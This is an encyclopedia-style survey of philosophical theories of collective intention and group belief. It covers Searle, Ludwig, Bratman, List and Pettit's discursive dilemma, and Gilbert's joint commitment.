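# Plural subjects, joint commitment and shared intention as models of collective will

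## What it means to say that a group intends or believes something

Collective intentionality is the capacity of several people to intend, believe, value or feel something together, as when a couple plans a holiday, a jury reaches a view or a team wants to win. The American philosopher John Searle gave the term its current meaning in a 1990 paper, "Collective Intentions and Actions", but the idea is far older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) lists Aristotle's notion of common striving and Rousseau's general will among its precursors.

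People often ascribe attitudes to groups, as when they say that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates ought to stay low, or that a tobacco company meant to mislead its customers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives two reasons not to treat all such talk as a convenient fiction. The first is that courts hold organisations literally responsible for what they do, which seems to require that the organisations literally intended something. The second is that people who ascribe attitudes to groups predict the groups' behaviour rather well. This reason is weaker, since false theories sometimes predict well too. Still, it is worth asking what would make the ascriptions true.

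A collective attitude is a belief, intention, goal or preference that someone ascribes to several people together, not just to each of them. Most of the debate concerns intention. To intend something is to have settled on doing it, in a way that guides further planning. For example, a person who intends to catch the early train stops wondering whether to go and works out when to leave the house.

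### Strangers and dancers in a park

Searle's best-known example begins with people sitting on the grass in various parts of a park. When it starts to rain, they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each could express his or her intention as "I am running to the shelter", and nobody's intention depends on anybody else's. Now suppose that the people are dancers in an outdoor ballet whose choreography has them all converge on the same spot. Their bodies may move exactly as the strangers' did, but only the dancers are doing something together.

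Since the movements are the same, Searle looked for the difference in the participants' minds. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, agrees that it must lie in their intentions and perhaps their other attitudes, "for everything else is constant". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* points to philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe, who explain intention through intentional action and not as a state behind it. They might decline to look for an inner difference. Wilby, in *Subject, Mode and Content in "We-Intentions"*, considers how the dancers interact as well as what is in their minds, because each dancer's movements partly control the others'. This suggests that an observer could find a difference by interfering. If half the dancers stopped, the rest would probably falter, whereas a stranger running from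 the rain would keep going if others stopped.

The strangers' intentions match, just as the dancers' do, so matching intentions cannot explain the difference between the two groups. Adding that everyone knows about the match doesn't explain it either. You and I may each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and each know the other's plan, without intending to visit it together.

### Adding up the members' attitudes

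On the simple summative account, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it, and group intention is defined in the same way. This is many people's first thought about group attitudes, and the British philosopher Anthony Quinton defended it in 1975. He argued that someone who says the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that all or most industrial workers are determined to do so. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, quote him calling talk of group beliefs "plainly metaphorical".

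One advantage of the account is that it requires only human minds. It also suits loose populations such as train passengers, who may all believe that they are going to London. Its vagueness about how many members must hold a belief may also be a strength. In *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, Broncano-Berrocal imagines the headline "Brits believe the UK should leave the European Union" after the 52 to 48 per cent vote for Brexit. Some readers would accept it and others would object that 52 per cent is not enough, and he thinks a definition should allow for that disagreement.

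The philosopher Margaret Gilbert began the attack on summative accounts in 1987, in *Modelling collective belief*. Suppose all the Zuni privately associate the north with force and destruction, but each hides the belief, expecting the others to mock it. An anthropologist who knew this could hardly say without qualification that the Zuni tribe believes it. The natural fix is to add common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. On this more complex summative account, a group believes something if and only if most members believe it and it is common knowledge in the group that they do.

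Broncano-Berrocal doubts that the repair is always right. In his example, every director on a company's board finds the chief executive obnoxious, but they all act friendly towards him to get promoted, so each assumes that the others like him. A shareholder who surveys the directors privately concludes that the board finds the chief executive obnoxious, and this does not sound like a mistake. But the shareholder has learned only what each director thinks individually, and predicting the board's next resolution would also require knowing whether any director would dare to speak up.

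Common knowledge does not help with another of Gilbert's cases. A college's Food Committee and Library Committee happen to have exactly the same members. Every member believes that the faculty drinks too much coffee, and everyone knows that the others believe it. The Food Committee holds this view, but the Library Committee has no view on the matter because it speaks only on library business. Both summative accounts imply that the two committees believe the same things. No formula that considers only who the members are, what they personally believe and what they know about each other could distinguish the committees.

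Defenders of the head count could follow the epistemologist Jennifer Lackey, who denies that a committee's remit limits what it can believe and so can say that the Library Committee does believe the claim about coffee. They could instead count only opinions that carry weight in settling a group's position, and add that nobody's opinion about coffee carries any weight in the Library Committee. That gives the intuitive verdict, but it explains the verdict by the committee's rules, when members' beliefs were supposed to explain it. Shokri, in a paper forthcoming in *Dialogue*, builds the group's perspective into the members' beliefs. A sufficient majority must believe that the claim holds given considerations that belong to this group, and must believe that the majority believes this too. The same people could then believe different things as members of each committee.

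The cases so far suggest that members' beliefs are not enough for a group belief. Two more examples suggest that they are not required either. The Internet Encyclopedia describes a group of politicians who, under pressure from their constituents, vote to ban an abortion procedure that none of them privately thinks should be illegal. Observers would probably say that the group believes the procedure should be illegal. Gilbert and Pilchman give an everyday example in which Joe remarks to Karen that it is a lovely day, and Karen politely agrees. When they meet Fred, who is grumbling about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Her statement seems true whatever she and Joe privately think.

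Lackey argues that an account of group belief must distinguish a group that sincerely states its view from a group that lies. Broncano-Berrocal illustrates the point with a naked king who appears before a dress-code committee. A fearsome guard asks whether the king's clothes are suitable for dinner, one member says that of course they are, and the rest nod. If going along with a statement together were enough for group belief, the committee would be sincere, but it is clearly lying. A summative account can explain this, because the members all see that the king is naked, so none of them believes the clothes are suitable.

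Some philosophers therefore prefer to say that groups accept claims rather than believe them. For L. Jonathan Cohen, to accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not it feels true. Gilbert and Pilchman reply that philosophers drew this distinction by studying individuals, and that we should not assume it applies unchanged to groups. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "believe". The politicians have at least taken a position that their group will act on, and an outsider who knew only their private convictions would have predicted the wrong law.

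Counting what individual members intend works even less well than counting what they believe, because a shared intention is supposed to coordinate what people do. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, imagines that you and I each intend to paint the same house and that this is common knowledge between us. We might still paint it separately and stay out of each other's way only by luck, since these two intentions would not lead either of us to fit our work to the other's.

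### Searle's we-intentions

Most writers in the field accept that a collective attitude is more than a sum of individual attitudes, and also that every attitude a person has is that person's own. These two claims are in tension, and Searle tried to keep both. He ruled out group minds because he thought all consciousness is in individual brains. He also held that what a person intends cannot depend on whether that person is right about the world, so even a brain in a vat, fed a perfect illusion, could have all the intentions an ordinary person has. On his view, the dancers are distinguished by an intention that each has in his or her own head, of the form "we intend to do this", which he called a we-intention. The individual's own task derives from it. A football player blocks an opponent as part of "our executing a pass play", and would otherwise have no reason to block him.

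In 1988, Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller analyzed we-intentions in terms of ordinary intentions and beliefs. On their analysis, a member of a group we-intends a joint action if she intends to do her part in it, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Tuomela has since denied that he meant it as a reduction. Searle objected with a counterexample about business school graduates who have learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, according to which people who pursue their own gain promote the general good without intending to. Each graduate intends to do his part in helping humanity by being as selfish as possible. Each believes that the others will do the same and that they all believe this of one another. The graduates seem to satisfy every clause of the analysis, yet they are not cooperating.

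Searle thought the missing ingredient was cooperation, but that adding it would make the analysis circular. If each graduate must intend to do his part in a *cooperative* activity, the analysis uses the notion it was supposed to explain. He concluded that we-intentions are primitive, meaning that no set of "I intend" states amounts to one, even when combined with beliefs about other people. His argument works well against the analysis he was criticising, but it is less clear that it defeats every richer combination of individual attitudes. Bratman's programme is an attempt to supply such a combination.

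Searle accepted the odd consequence that a person can have a we-intention that nobody else shares. Suppose I see you beside a stalled car, think you are pushing it, and start pushing too, with the thought "we are pushing the car". On Searle's view, I have a we-intention even if you are only stretching your calves before a run, or if I am hallucinating and you do not exist. Searle could reasonably say that I have a we-intention and merely fail to share it with anyone. But he then needs to explain how several people's we-intentions must be related for those people to share an intention, and he says very little about that.

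Ludwig illustrates the point with three inmates of three distant institutions for the criminally insane. Each dreams that an angel has ordered him or her to help unknown partners blow up the Golden Gate Bridge. By coincidence, they all escape, plant their explosives on the same day and set them off at about five in the afternoon. They blow up the bridge together, and each thinks of the job as "ours", but they do not do it together *intentionally*, because only chance connects them.

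Ludwig also doubts that a special kind of intending exists. If you are pushing a car and a passer-by joins in, you come to believe you have help, and you now intend to push the car with the other person. The change seems to be in what you intend, and it is hard to see why your state of mind should also have changed to a different psychological type.

### Ludwig's reading of "we"

Part of the temptation to believe in group minds comes from grammar. In "I sang the national anthem" the word "I" picks out the singer, so in "We sang the national anthem" the word "we" ought to pick out a singer as well, namely a group. Ludwig (2007), in *Collective Intentional Behavior from the Standpoint of Semantics*, argues that this is a mistake about how such sentences work. He starts from Donald Davidson's analysis of action sentences, on which "I sang the anthem" means roughly that there was an event, it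 was a singing of the anthem, and I was its agent. Ludwig adds that nobody else was. With "we" as the subject, there are two things to generalise over, events and members, and the order matters:

- Distributive reading: for each one of us, there was a singing of the anthem of which that person was the only agent.
- Collective reading: there was a singing of the anthem of which each one of us, and nobody else, was an agent.

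"Everyone loves someone" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that each person loves someone or other, or that everyone loves the same person. Adding "together" to the sentence about the anthem selects the collective reading. The individual singers are the only agents on either reading.

Joint action in this thin sense need not be intentional. People poison the environment together, for example, though none of them intends to. For a joint action to be intentional, each member must intend that there be one event of which all the members are agents. Ludwig adds that each must intend to act on a shared plan. He needs this second condition to handle a case of two colour-blind painters. Each intends that they paint a house red, believes that the other wants it green, and secretly puts red paint into the cans marked "green". Their intentions match, but each thinks he is tricking the other,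 and neither could sincerely say "We intend to paint the house red."

This lets Ludwig answer the business-school case without positing a primitive we-intention. Each graduate intends his own gain, but none intends that they help humanity together, so their intentions lack the right content. Unlike many others, Ludwig also denies that joint intentional action requires common knowledge.

If Ludwig is right, the truth of "we" sentences gives no reason to believe in group agents, though it does not follow that there are none. His analysis covers only plural subjects, not "Congress" or "General Motors", but he expects that it will extend to them. The two committees show why the extension is not straightforward. "We" refers to the same people at both meetings, so on an analysis in terms of members, the difference must lie in something else about them, such as the roles in which they act. Johannes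 Himmelreich has objected to the analysis with a case in which majority votes on connected questions contradict one another. Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, replies that the objection depends on a simplified version of his view.

### Four places to put the "we"

An intention has a subject, a content (what the subject intends), and what philosophers call a mode, which makes it an intention rather than, say, a hope. The collective element could be in any of the three. Ludwig and Bratman put it in the content, while Searle, on one reading that Wilby discusses, puts it in the mode. The table sets out the four most influential accounts, using the trip to the Taj Mahal as the example.

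| Account | Where the collective element lies | What makes "we intend to visit the Taj Mahal" true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Bratman | Content | Each of us intends that *we* visit it, and our intentions interlock |
| Raimo Tuomela, in his later work | Manner | Each of us intends the visit as a member of the group, not as a private person |
| Margaret Gilbert | Subject | We have jointly committed ourselves to intend the visit as a body |
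| Christian List and Philip Pettit | Output of a procedure | Our group has a way of forming consistent attitudes from its members' judgments, and this intention is a result of it |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Pettit's view with Gilbert's because both treat a group as the bearer of an attitude. Gilbert starts with two people on a walk and asks what binds them. Pettit asks whether an organised group can meet the general conditions for being an agent, which has little to do with whether its members feel or intend anything in common. The encyclopedia gives the example of a graduate student in physics whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student does research, teaches undergraduates and thinks about the mortgage. If the country has the aim of beating the Soviet Union, the student serves that aim without sharing it. On Bratman's account,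 by contrast, two people share an intention to visit the Taj Mahal only if each of them intends that they go.

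## Group attitudes formed by aggregating members' judgments

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit build their account of group attitudes around a difficulty with voting. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, illustrates it with three colleagues who land in Chicago and must decide whether to take the train from the airport. They agree that they should take it if and only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails on one count, but they disagree about which.

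| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it safe enough? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it quick enough? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it scenic enough? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we take it? | No | No | No | No |

Each traveller's views are consistent. But if the group adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the train meets all the conditions for taking it and also that the travellers should not take it. This can happen because each majority is a different pair of travellers, and nobody belongs to all three.

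The travellers would not take the train if they voted only on whether to take it. Under a premise-based procedure, they would vote on the reasons and derive the conclusion from those votes, and would then take the train even though none of them thinks they should.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first identified the problem in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two of three judges may find that there was a contract, and two may find that the defendant's conduct would have broken it, but if only one judge finds both, the majority will find him not liable. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that gives reasons for its decisions. A group that lets the majority decide every question may contradict itself, so to stay consistent it will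 sometimes have to overrule the majority.

The questions can come up at different times. In one of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it considers whether to spend more on everything else. One member would pay for defence by cutting other spending, another would do the reverse, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is workable, but majorities oppose the tax rise and favour both kinds of spending. The party never voted on a set of reasons, but its earlier votes serve as premises for the September decision.

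### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that no voting rule can avoid the problem while meeting three conditions that majority voting meets. They consider a group of two or more people who judge two logically independent claims, P and Q, together with the claim "P and Q" and its denial. Every member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed, and the group's judgments must be too. The table explains these three requirements and the three conditions on the rule, and describes what a group does if it gives one of them up.

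| Condition | What it requires | What a group does without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of views that rational members might hold | Brings members' views closer together before voting |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which view | Lets one person or a small body decide |
| Systematicity | The group's judgment on a claim depends only on members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim | Decides some claims first and derives the others |
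| Completeness | The group accepts each claim or its denial | Accepts only claims with very wide support |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a claim and its denial | Contradicts itself |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts | Ignores the implications of its own views |

To prove this, suppose one of three people accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Then P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q", which contradicts "not both P and Q". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted the denial. But "P and Q" implies P, so the group must accept P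 after all.

The same argument works for larger odd-numbered groups, because adding pairs of people with opposite views keeps support for the three claims equal. In an even-numbered group, half the members might accept "P and Q" while the other half deny it, and the rule would then have to accept both "P and Q" and its negation, or neither.

The premise-based procedure violates systematicity, because the group's decision can change when nobody's view of that decision has changed. Suppose traveller A also came to think that the train was unsafe. All three would still oppose taking it, but the group would now judge the train unsafe and decide not to take it. A could also produce this result by lying about safety, so the procedure sometimes rewards insincere votes.

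Logic does not settle which claims should serve as premises, either. The travellers could treat their unanimous opposition to the train as fixed and instead drop one of the majority's favourable judgments about it. To work out what the group thinks, an outsider therefore has to know both the members' opinions and which questions the group decides first.

Some of the other ways to avoid inconsistency work well in special circumstances. List showed that majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of members can be lined up with each claim's supporters all on one side of its opponents. The group then adopts the views of whoever is in the middle. A group with *k* questions to decide can also guarantee consistency by requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. The travellers have four questions, so they would need more than three quarters, which for three people means unanimity.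 They would agree not to take the train but have no collective view about what was wrong with it. List and Pettit think a group that needed this much agreement would rarely get anything done.

### What makes a group an agent

To be an agent, a group needs more than a procedure for reaching consistent judgments. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* gives three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient. An agent must have states that represent the world, as beliefs do; states that motivate it, as desires do; and the capacity to process both and act on them. A company might meet these conditions if its board tracks sales, has adopted a sales goal, and can get its staff to carry out a plan when sales fall short.

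The test is functional, so it concerns what the states do, not what they are made of. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) describes a simple robot that finds fallen cups and bottles on a table and stands them up. The robot counts as an agent because it adjusts to objects of different sizes and shapes in different places. A sunflower that turns to follow the sun does not count, because it copes with too little variation. List is more generous and allows that even a thermostat might be a trivial agent. Neither requires consciousness, so an organisation could pass this test without having any experiences.

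Pettit thinks that groups with a purpose come under great pressure to keep their judgments consistent over time. Such a group has to make judgments about how to achieve its purpose, and its discussions leave a record of them. Sooner or later, the record will imply an answer to some new question. A group that regularly ignored such answers would work against its own purpose, and nobody would take it seriously. It could sometimes revise an old judgment to fit the current majority, but if it always did so, its commitments would be worthless. So it has to let past judgments settle some new questions, whatever most of its members now think.

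A group that does this forms, drops and acts on judgments much as a rational agent would. Pettit sees no good reason to dismiss this as a mere appearance of agency. He admits that such a group has no perceptions or memory of its own, and that it has views only on matters connected with its purpose. But he even calls it a person, if a "crudely robotic" one, because others can hold it to its word. If a poll finds that the public wants lower taxes and higher spending on everything, it would be unfair to accuse the public of contradicting itself, since each respondent may be consistent and the public has no way of reviewing its combined opinions. The accusation would be fair against a political party with the same policies, because a party can review them.

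### A gap between the group and its members

A sceptic might object that counting the group as a thinker alongside its members counts the same thinkers twice. Pettit replies with an example with the same voting pattern as the travellers' case. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the protection would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, but every worker votes against the sacrifice. Under the premise-based procedure, the chairperson can announce that the company intends to forgo the rise before any worker intends this. The workers form their own intentions in response, so those intentions are effects of the group's intention and cannot constitute it.

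The example defeats the simple summative account. Pettit still accepts that the group's attitudes depend on the members' judgments and on their readiness to follow the procedure.

Roth objects that if each traveller personally intends to keep the group's decisions consistent, that intention explains why all three board the train. They may have this intention because they like the group to be consistent, or because somebody is paying them. Either way, the group's attitudes seem to differ from its members' only because the table omits this intention.

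The force of this objection depends on why we should believe in group minds. One possible reason is that the best theory of social behaviour needs them. The objection would then matter less, however confused or irrational the members were, but Pettit has not identified a strong enough theory. The alternative is that the participants themselves find they have to keep the group consistent. Roth asks whether it is the group or its individual members who find this. If it is the group, the argument assumes the group mind it was meant to establish. If it is the members, they need a reason to act against their own judgment of the train, and any such reason helps explain the group's behaviour without a group mind.

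One reply is that the intention to keep the group consistent cannot explain the boarding on its own, because it has nothing to do with trains until the group has accepted the three premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also concedes that the objection rests on strong and disputable assumptions about how to explain a group's rationality. The group also differs from a puppet. A puppet needs no mind because the puppeteer already has the intentions that the puppet seems to have, but none of the travellers had concluded that they should take the train.

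This reply seems right about prediction. Someone who knew only that all three members opposed taking the train and wanted the group to be consistent could not work out what they would do. The reply is less convincing as a proof that the group has a separate mind, since the votes on the premises are also facts about the members.

A group whose leader decides everything does resemble a puppet, because its views are the leader's views. Yet Pettit allows that a group can become an agent by following an authorised spokesperson. So on his account the gap is evidence that some groups have minds of their own, but a group can be an agent without that gap.

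Roth also asks how a group can carry out what it intends. An intention is supposed to settle what to do, but Pettit holds that individuals always decide for themselves whether to act on a group's behalf. If a decision depends on one member who is free to reconsider it, it is hard to see how the group has settled what to do.

Suppose a university department decides to ask its chair to reconsider an appointment, and the person it chooses to tell the chair forgets. The department seems to have failed to follow through on its decision. But if a group only needs to be able to predict that someone will act, the department has just made a bad forecast. Roth suggests instead that members can act directly on the group's intention without first deciding whether to.

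### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

Some of the disagreement about group minds may come from using the same words for different things. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014) separates them as follows:

- An aggregate attitude is a summary of members' attitudes, such as the result of an opinion poll.
- A common attitude is one that every member holds, where it is common knowledge that they all hold it.
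- A corporate attitude is one that the group holds as an agent in its own right.

The travellers could have all three kinds of attitude at once, so there would be no single answer to what they think. Their aggregate attitude, as measured by a survey, would be that they should not take the train. If they had told each other their conclusions, this would also be their common attitude. But if they were organised well enough to be an agent and used the premise-based procedure, their corporate attitude would be that they should take it.

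Aggregate attitudes depend on the rule used to calculate them. For example, traders in the Iowa Presidential Election Market could buy a bet that paid one dollar if Barack Obama won in 2012. A price of 60 cents would reflect an aggregate estimate that he had about a 60 per cent chance. The traders need not have thought of themselves as a group. Aggregate attitudes can also be inconsistent even when no one has made a mistake, as in the majority column of the travellers' table.

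Common attitudes matter more within a group because they help its members coordinate. List describes two generals who can win only by attacking together, but who must communicate through a messenger the enemy might capture. However many messages they exchange, whoever sent the last one cannot be sure it arrived, so they never reach a common belief that both will attack. If each member of a group is consistent, their common attitudes will be too, since each member holds all of them. But people can easily be wrong about which attitudes are common. For example, students may keep drinking heavily at parties because each wrongly believes that the others are more comfortable with it.

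Of the three kinds of collective attitude, only corporate attitudes imply that there is a group agent. List thinks Gilbert's plural subjects, which she thinks arise when people jointly commit to something, resemble group agents more than people with common attitudes. He doubts that we need to posit a new subject every time people do something together, because common attitudes might explain how they coordinate.

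### Joint action without a group agent

Pettit and David Schweikard argued in 2006 that people can act jointly without forming a group agent. Pettit has since illustrated the point with strangers on a beach who see a child drowning. Nobody can reach the child alone, but it is obvious to everyone that they could form a human chain into the water. They do so, acting together for a shared purpose.

Suppose the strangers had found a life raft on the beach, or had been hiking and seen a child on a crumbling cliff. We could guess what such helpful people would do, but nothing about the group determines it. A company or a church, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do as circumstances change, and it can keep using them as its members change. In Pettit's view, the strangers were not an agent because they had a plan for saving the child but no plan for making further plans.

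A group agent therefore needs more organisation than the strangers had, but it may need less goodwill. In 2003, Pettit suggested that members could endorse a group's procedures either by voting for them or by not leaving or objecting when they had the power to. His more recent account requires only that members knowingly go along with their own roles and other people's. This distinguishes them from ants, whose contributions to the colony are more or less automatic. But members may go along unwillingly, and they may have no acceptable alternative, like workers who would starve if they refused the job.

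Members also do not have to want what the group wants. Pettit compares such members to a mountaineer who knows that a climb will endanger her health and regrets this, but climbs anyway. Endangering her health is not her aim. In the same way, an employee can help a company achieve its goals while caring only about her wages, provided she realises that her work contributes to what the company does.

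This account therefore does not require members to commit themselves to one another. A group agent can make commitments of its own, such as promising to deliver goods to a customer, without its members having promised each other anything. If one employee stops doing her share, the company may have a complaint against her under her contract, but List and Pettit's conditions do not imply that her colleagues have one too.

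## Joint commitment and the plural subject

Margaret Gilbert's account starts from the complaints that people who act together can make against each other. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, a lecture from a debate with Bratman, she describes José walking to the bank with Marta. If José suddenly stops, Marta is in a position to tell him off and demand that he start walking again, but it is not obvious that a bystander would be.

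Gilbert thinks an account of acting together should explain four things:

- Directed obligation: each party owes it to the others to do his or her part, and they have the standing to demand it.
- Concurrence: a party normally needs the others' agreement to drop out without fault.
- Disjunction: what the parties are aiming at together need not be a personal goal of any of them.
- Motivational sufficiency: the collective goal can still explain why each of them pursues it.

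Standing is the authority to make a demand. Marta can have it without being justified in using it, since it might be better to ask José whether something is wrong. A robber with a gun can order you to hand over your money, but he has no standing in this sense to demand it.

Disjunction is the most disputed item on the list. Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, illustrates it with Ned and Olive, who plan to hike to the top of a hill. Ned soon realises the climb will be too much for him and decides to go only halfway, but he puts off telling Olive. They then meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive says they intend to go to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's answer is true, and would be true even if she too had secretly decided to turn back. If so, two people can share an intention that neither personally intends to carry out.

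Gilbert also thinks that the words "We are storming the Bastille" can explain why someone is rushing forward, even if he has no such goal of his own.

### How people commit themselves jointly

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, illustrates commitment with an ordinary decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. Even if she chose the café on a whim, she has made a mistake, because she is acting against a decision she has not changed. All else being equal, she ought to do what she decided to do, where the "ought" is rational rather than moral. Since she made the commitment alone, she can cancel it alone by changing her mind.

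A joint commitment is a similar constraint that several people impose on themselves together. In the basic case, each party openly expresses readiness to commit them all in a certain way. Once everyone has done so and this is common knowledge among them, they are jointly committed. Suppose Bob asks Lily, "Shall we dance?" and she replies, "Yes! Let's." Bob was offering to help create a single commitment for both of them, rather than making a personal commitment to dance on condition that Lily made one too. The joint commitment came into existence when she answered.

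People can become jointly committed without an explicit agreement. In one of Gilbert's examples, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and they exchange pleased glances and start planning the trip. People can also become jointly committed under pressure. Gilbert thinks that if I threaten to blow up your house unless you agree to play tennis with me tomorrow, and you say "Okay, let's do it!", you owe me the game. You might still be justified in not turning up, and I might be wrong to rebuke you for it.

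Non-basic joint commitments come from a process that the parties have already jointly committed to accept. For example, Jane tells her husband Tom, "You decide where we go," and he says, "Okay!" If he then picks a destination, he commits them both, although Jane never expressed readiness to go to that place. An outsider would need to know what process the couple had set up, and what limits they had put on it, to know what they are committed to. A leader's decisions could commit a group in the same way.

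A joint commitment also commits each party individually, since each must help to fulfil it. José's individual commitment to keep walking depends on the joint one, so he cannot cancel it just by changing his mind.

Gilbert calls any people who are jointly committed a plural subject. She says this doesn't mean a new centre of consciousness, though the name may suggest one. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, notes that some of her earlier work seemed to describe an additional, composite individual, but he reads her as now meaning only the jointly committed people themselves. On this reading, she avoids List's worry about positing a new subject whenever people do something together.

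### Believing and intending "as a body"

A joint commitment is always a commitment to do something "as a body", where doing includes intending, believing and having a goal. Each party must speak and act so that together they emulate, as far as possible, a single holder of the attitude. Suppose you and I have the goal of giving the spare room one coat of paint. If you have just painted a wall, I shouldn't paint it again, because a single painter with that goal would not.

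On Gilbert's account, a shared intention is a joint commitment to intend something as a body, and a collective belief is a joint commitment to believe something as a body. People act together when they are jointly committed to a goal and each acts in light of that commitment to promote the goal.

Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, uses one of Gilbert's examples to show what joint commitment requires of someone who privately disagrees. Roz thinks war is never justified. Mark forcefully asserts that a defensive war is justifiable, and she says "Yes, indeed" to avoid an argument. Gilbert thinks either of them could now truly say, "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable," even if Mark did not believe it either.

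Roz must state the collective view when the occasion calls for it, and she cannot flatly contradict it, but she does not have to change her mind or pretend that she has. She can say, "I personally do not believe that," because "I personally" makes clear that she is not speaking for the two of them. If she leaves out those words, Mark has the standing to rebuke her. Such a commitment also covers conduct other than assertion. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believe that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not look amazed when he tells her that he is about to prove an important theorem.

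Gilbert's account can distinguish the Food Committee from the Library Committee, even though they have the same members, because the members have committed themselves to a view about coffee as the Food Committee but not as the Library Committee. The committee that praises the naked king's clothes is harder for Gilbert, since each member openly went along with the claim. If she replied that they were only ready to deceive the guard, and not to believe anything as a body, then an outsider who heard them could not tell whether they had formed a belief or told a lie.

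Critics whom Gilbert calls rejectionists say that she is describing acceptance, not belief. They argue that beliefs aim at truth and nobody can form one at will, but Roz chose to agree to avoid an argument. As Townsend reports, Gilbert replies that Roz's motive helped to cause the collective belief but was not the pair's reason for holding it. In one of her examples, the representatives of three allied states each have their own reasons for wanting to stop bombing a country. They discuss whether the bombing will achieve the alliance's goal, agree that it probably won't, and give up the alliance's earlier belief that it would. The alliance thus changes its belief because of evidence, whatever its members' private motives.

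Townsend accepts this verdict but thinks Gilbert has misdescribed what the representatives commit themselves to. Suppose the members of a tobacco company jointly commit themselves to believe that smoking does not cause cancer, because the belief would be good for business. They have settled whether the belief would be useful, but not whether it is true. He proposes that a group believes something only if its members have settled whether it is true and are jointly committed to its truth. The alliance meets this condition, but Roz and Mark probably do not.

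The difference could matter when predicting what a group will do. A group that has settled whether a claim is true should reconsider it when new evidence comes in. The tobacco company would be more likely to reconsider if the belief stopped being profitable.

### Why the parties owe each other something

Gilbert still needs to explain why José owes it to Marta to keep walking, which does not follow from the fact that he ought to. Gilbert borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that to demand something with standing is to demand it as one's own. Marta and José jointly determined how each ought to act. As a co-author of the commitment, Marta has a claim on what José does next, much as if the two had "put their dibs" on each other's future actions. She can therefore call him to order, but the bystander, who had no part in making the commitment, cannot.

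A natural alternative is to explain José's obligation morally, since Marta may have come to rely on him. The moral philosopher Thomas Scanlon has proposed a principle of fidelity to explain why it is wrong to break promises, but Gilbert has two objections to extending it to shared intentions. First, reliance develops after people form a shared intention, whereas the obligation seems to come with the intention itself. Second, the principle would show only that José is morally required to keep walking, not that Marta has the standing to demand it.

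Gilbert thinks that the obligation exists even when the parties intend something evil. If Ulrich and Vance jointly commit to a terrible act, each owes it to the other to do his part, although neither ought to do it, all things considered. Bratman has objected that people cannot be obligated to carry out an immoral plan. Gilbert replies that he may be right about moral obligation, but that she is describing a different kind of obligation.

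In *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, her response to Bratman's side of the debate, Gilbert separates the obligations of joint commitment from other concerns that arise when people act together. Suppose you and four others come back from a stag hunt, and one of them serves everyone but you a large piece of meat. You may feel that this is unfair, but Gilbert counts fairness as a moral idea, not as part of what it is to be jointly committed.

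Some critics doubt that there is any such non-moral obligation. Miller, reviewing Gilbert's book *Joint Commitment*, notes that the obligation is supposed to be neither moral nor legal, yet violating it is supposed to be more serious than making a mistake like Sophia's, which wrongs nobody. He argues that the obvious source of any obligation between Ned and Olive is their agreement, so joint commitment isn't needed to explain it. Gilbert would reply that an agreement is itself a kind of joint commitment, and that this is why agreements bind people whatever they have agreed to do.

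So each side can explain the same rebukes. Gilbert's explanation has the advantage that it covers Jake and Kirsten, who never made an agreement. Its weak point is the step from "we made this commitment together" to "you owe it to me". The comparison to owning another person's future action makes that step intuitive but does little to prove it.

### Is the account circular?

The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela objected that Gilbert's account is circular because it explains joint commitment in terms of people's readiness to be jointly committed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that expressions of readiness are the conditions under which a joint commitment comes about, not a definition of it. This removes the circularity, but joint commitment then needs a separate definition. Gilbert offers one when she describes it as a constraint that several people impose on themselves as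 one and can normally remove only together.

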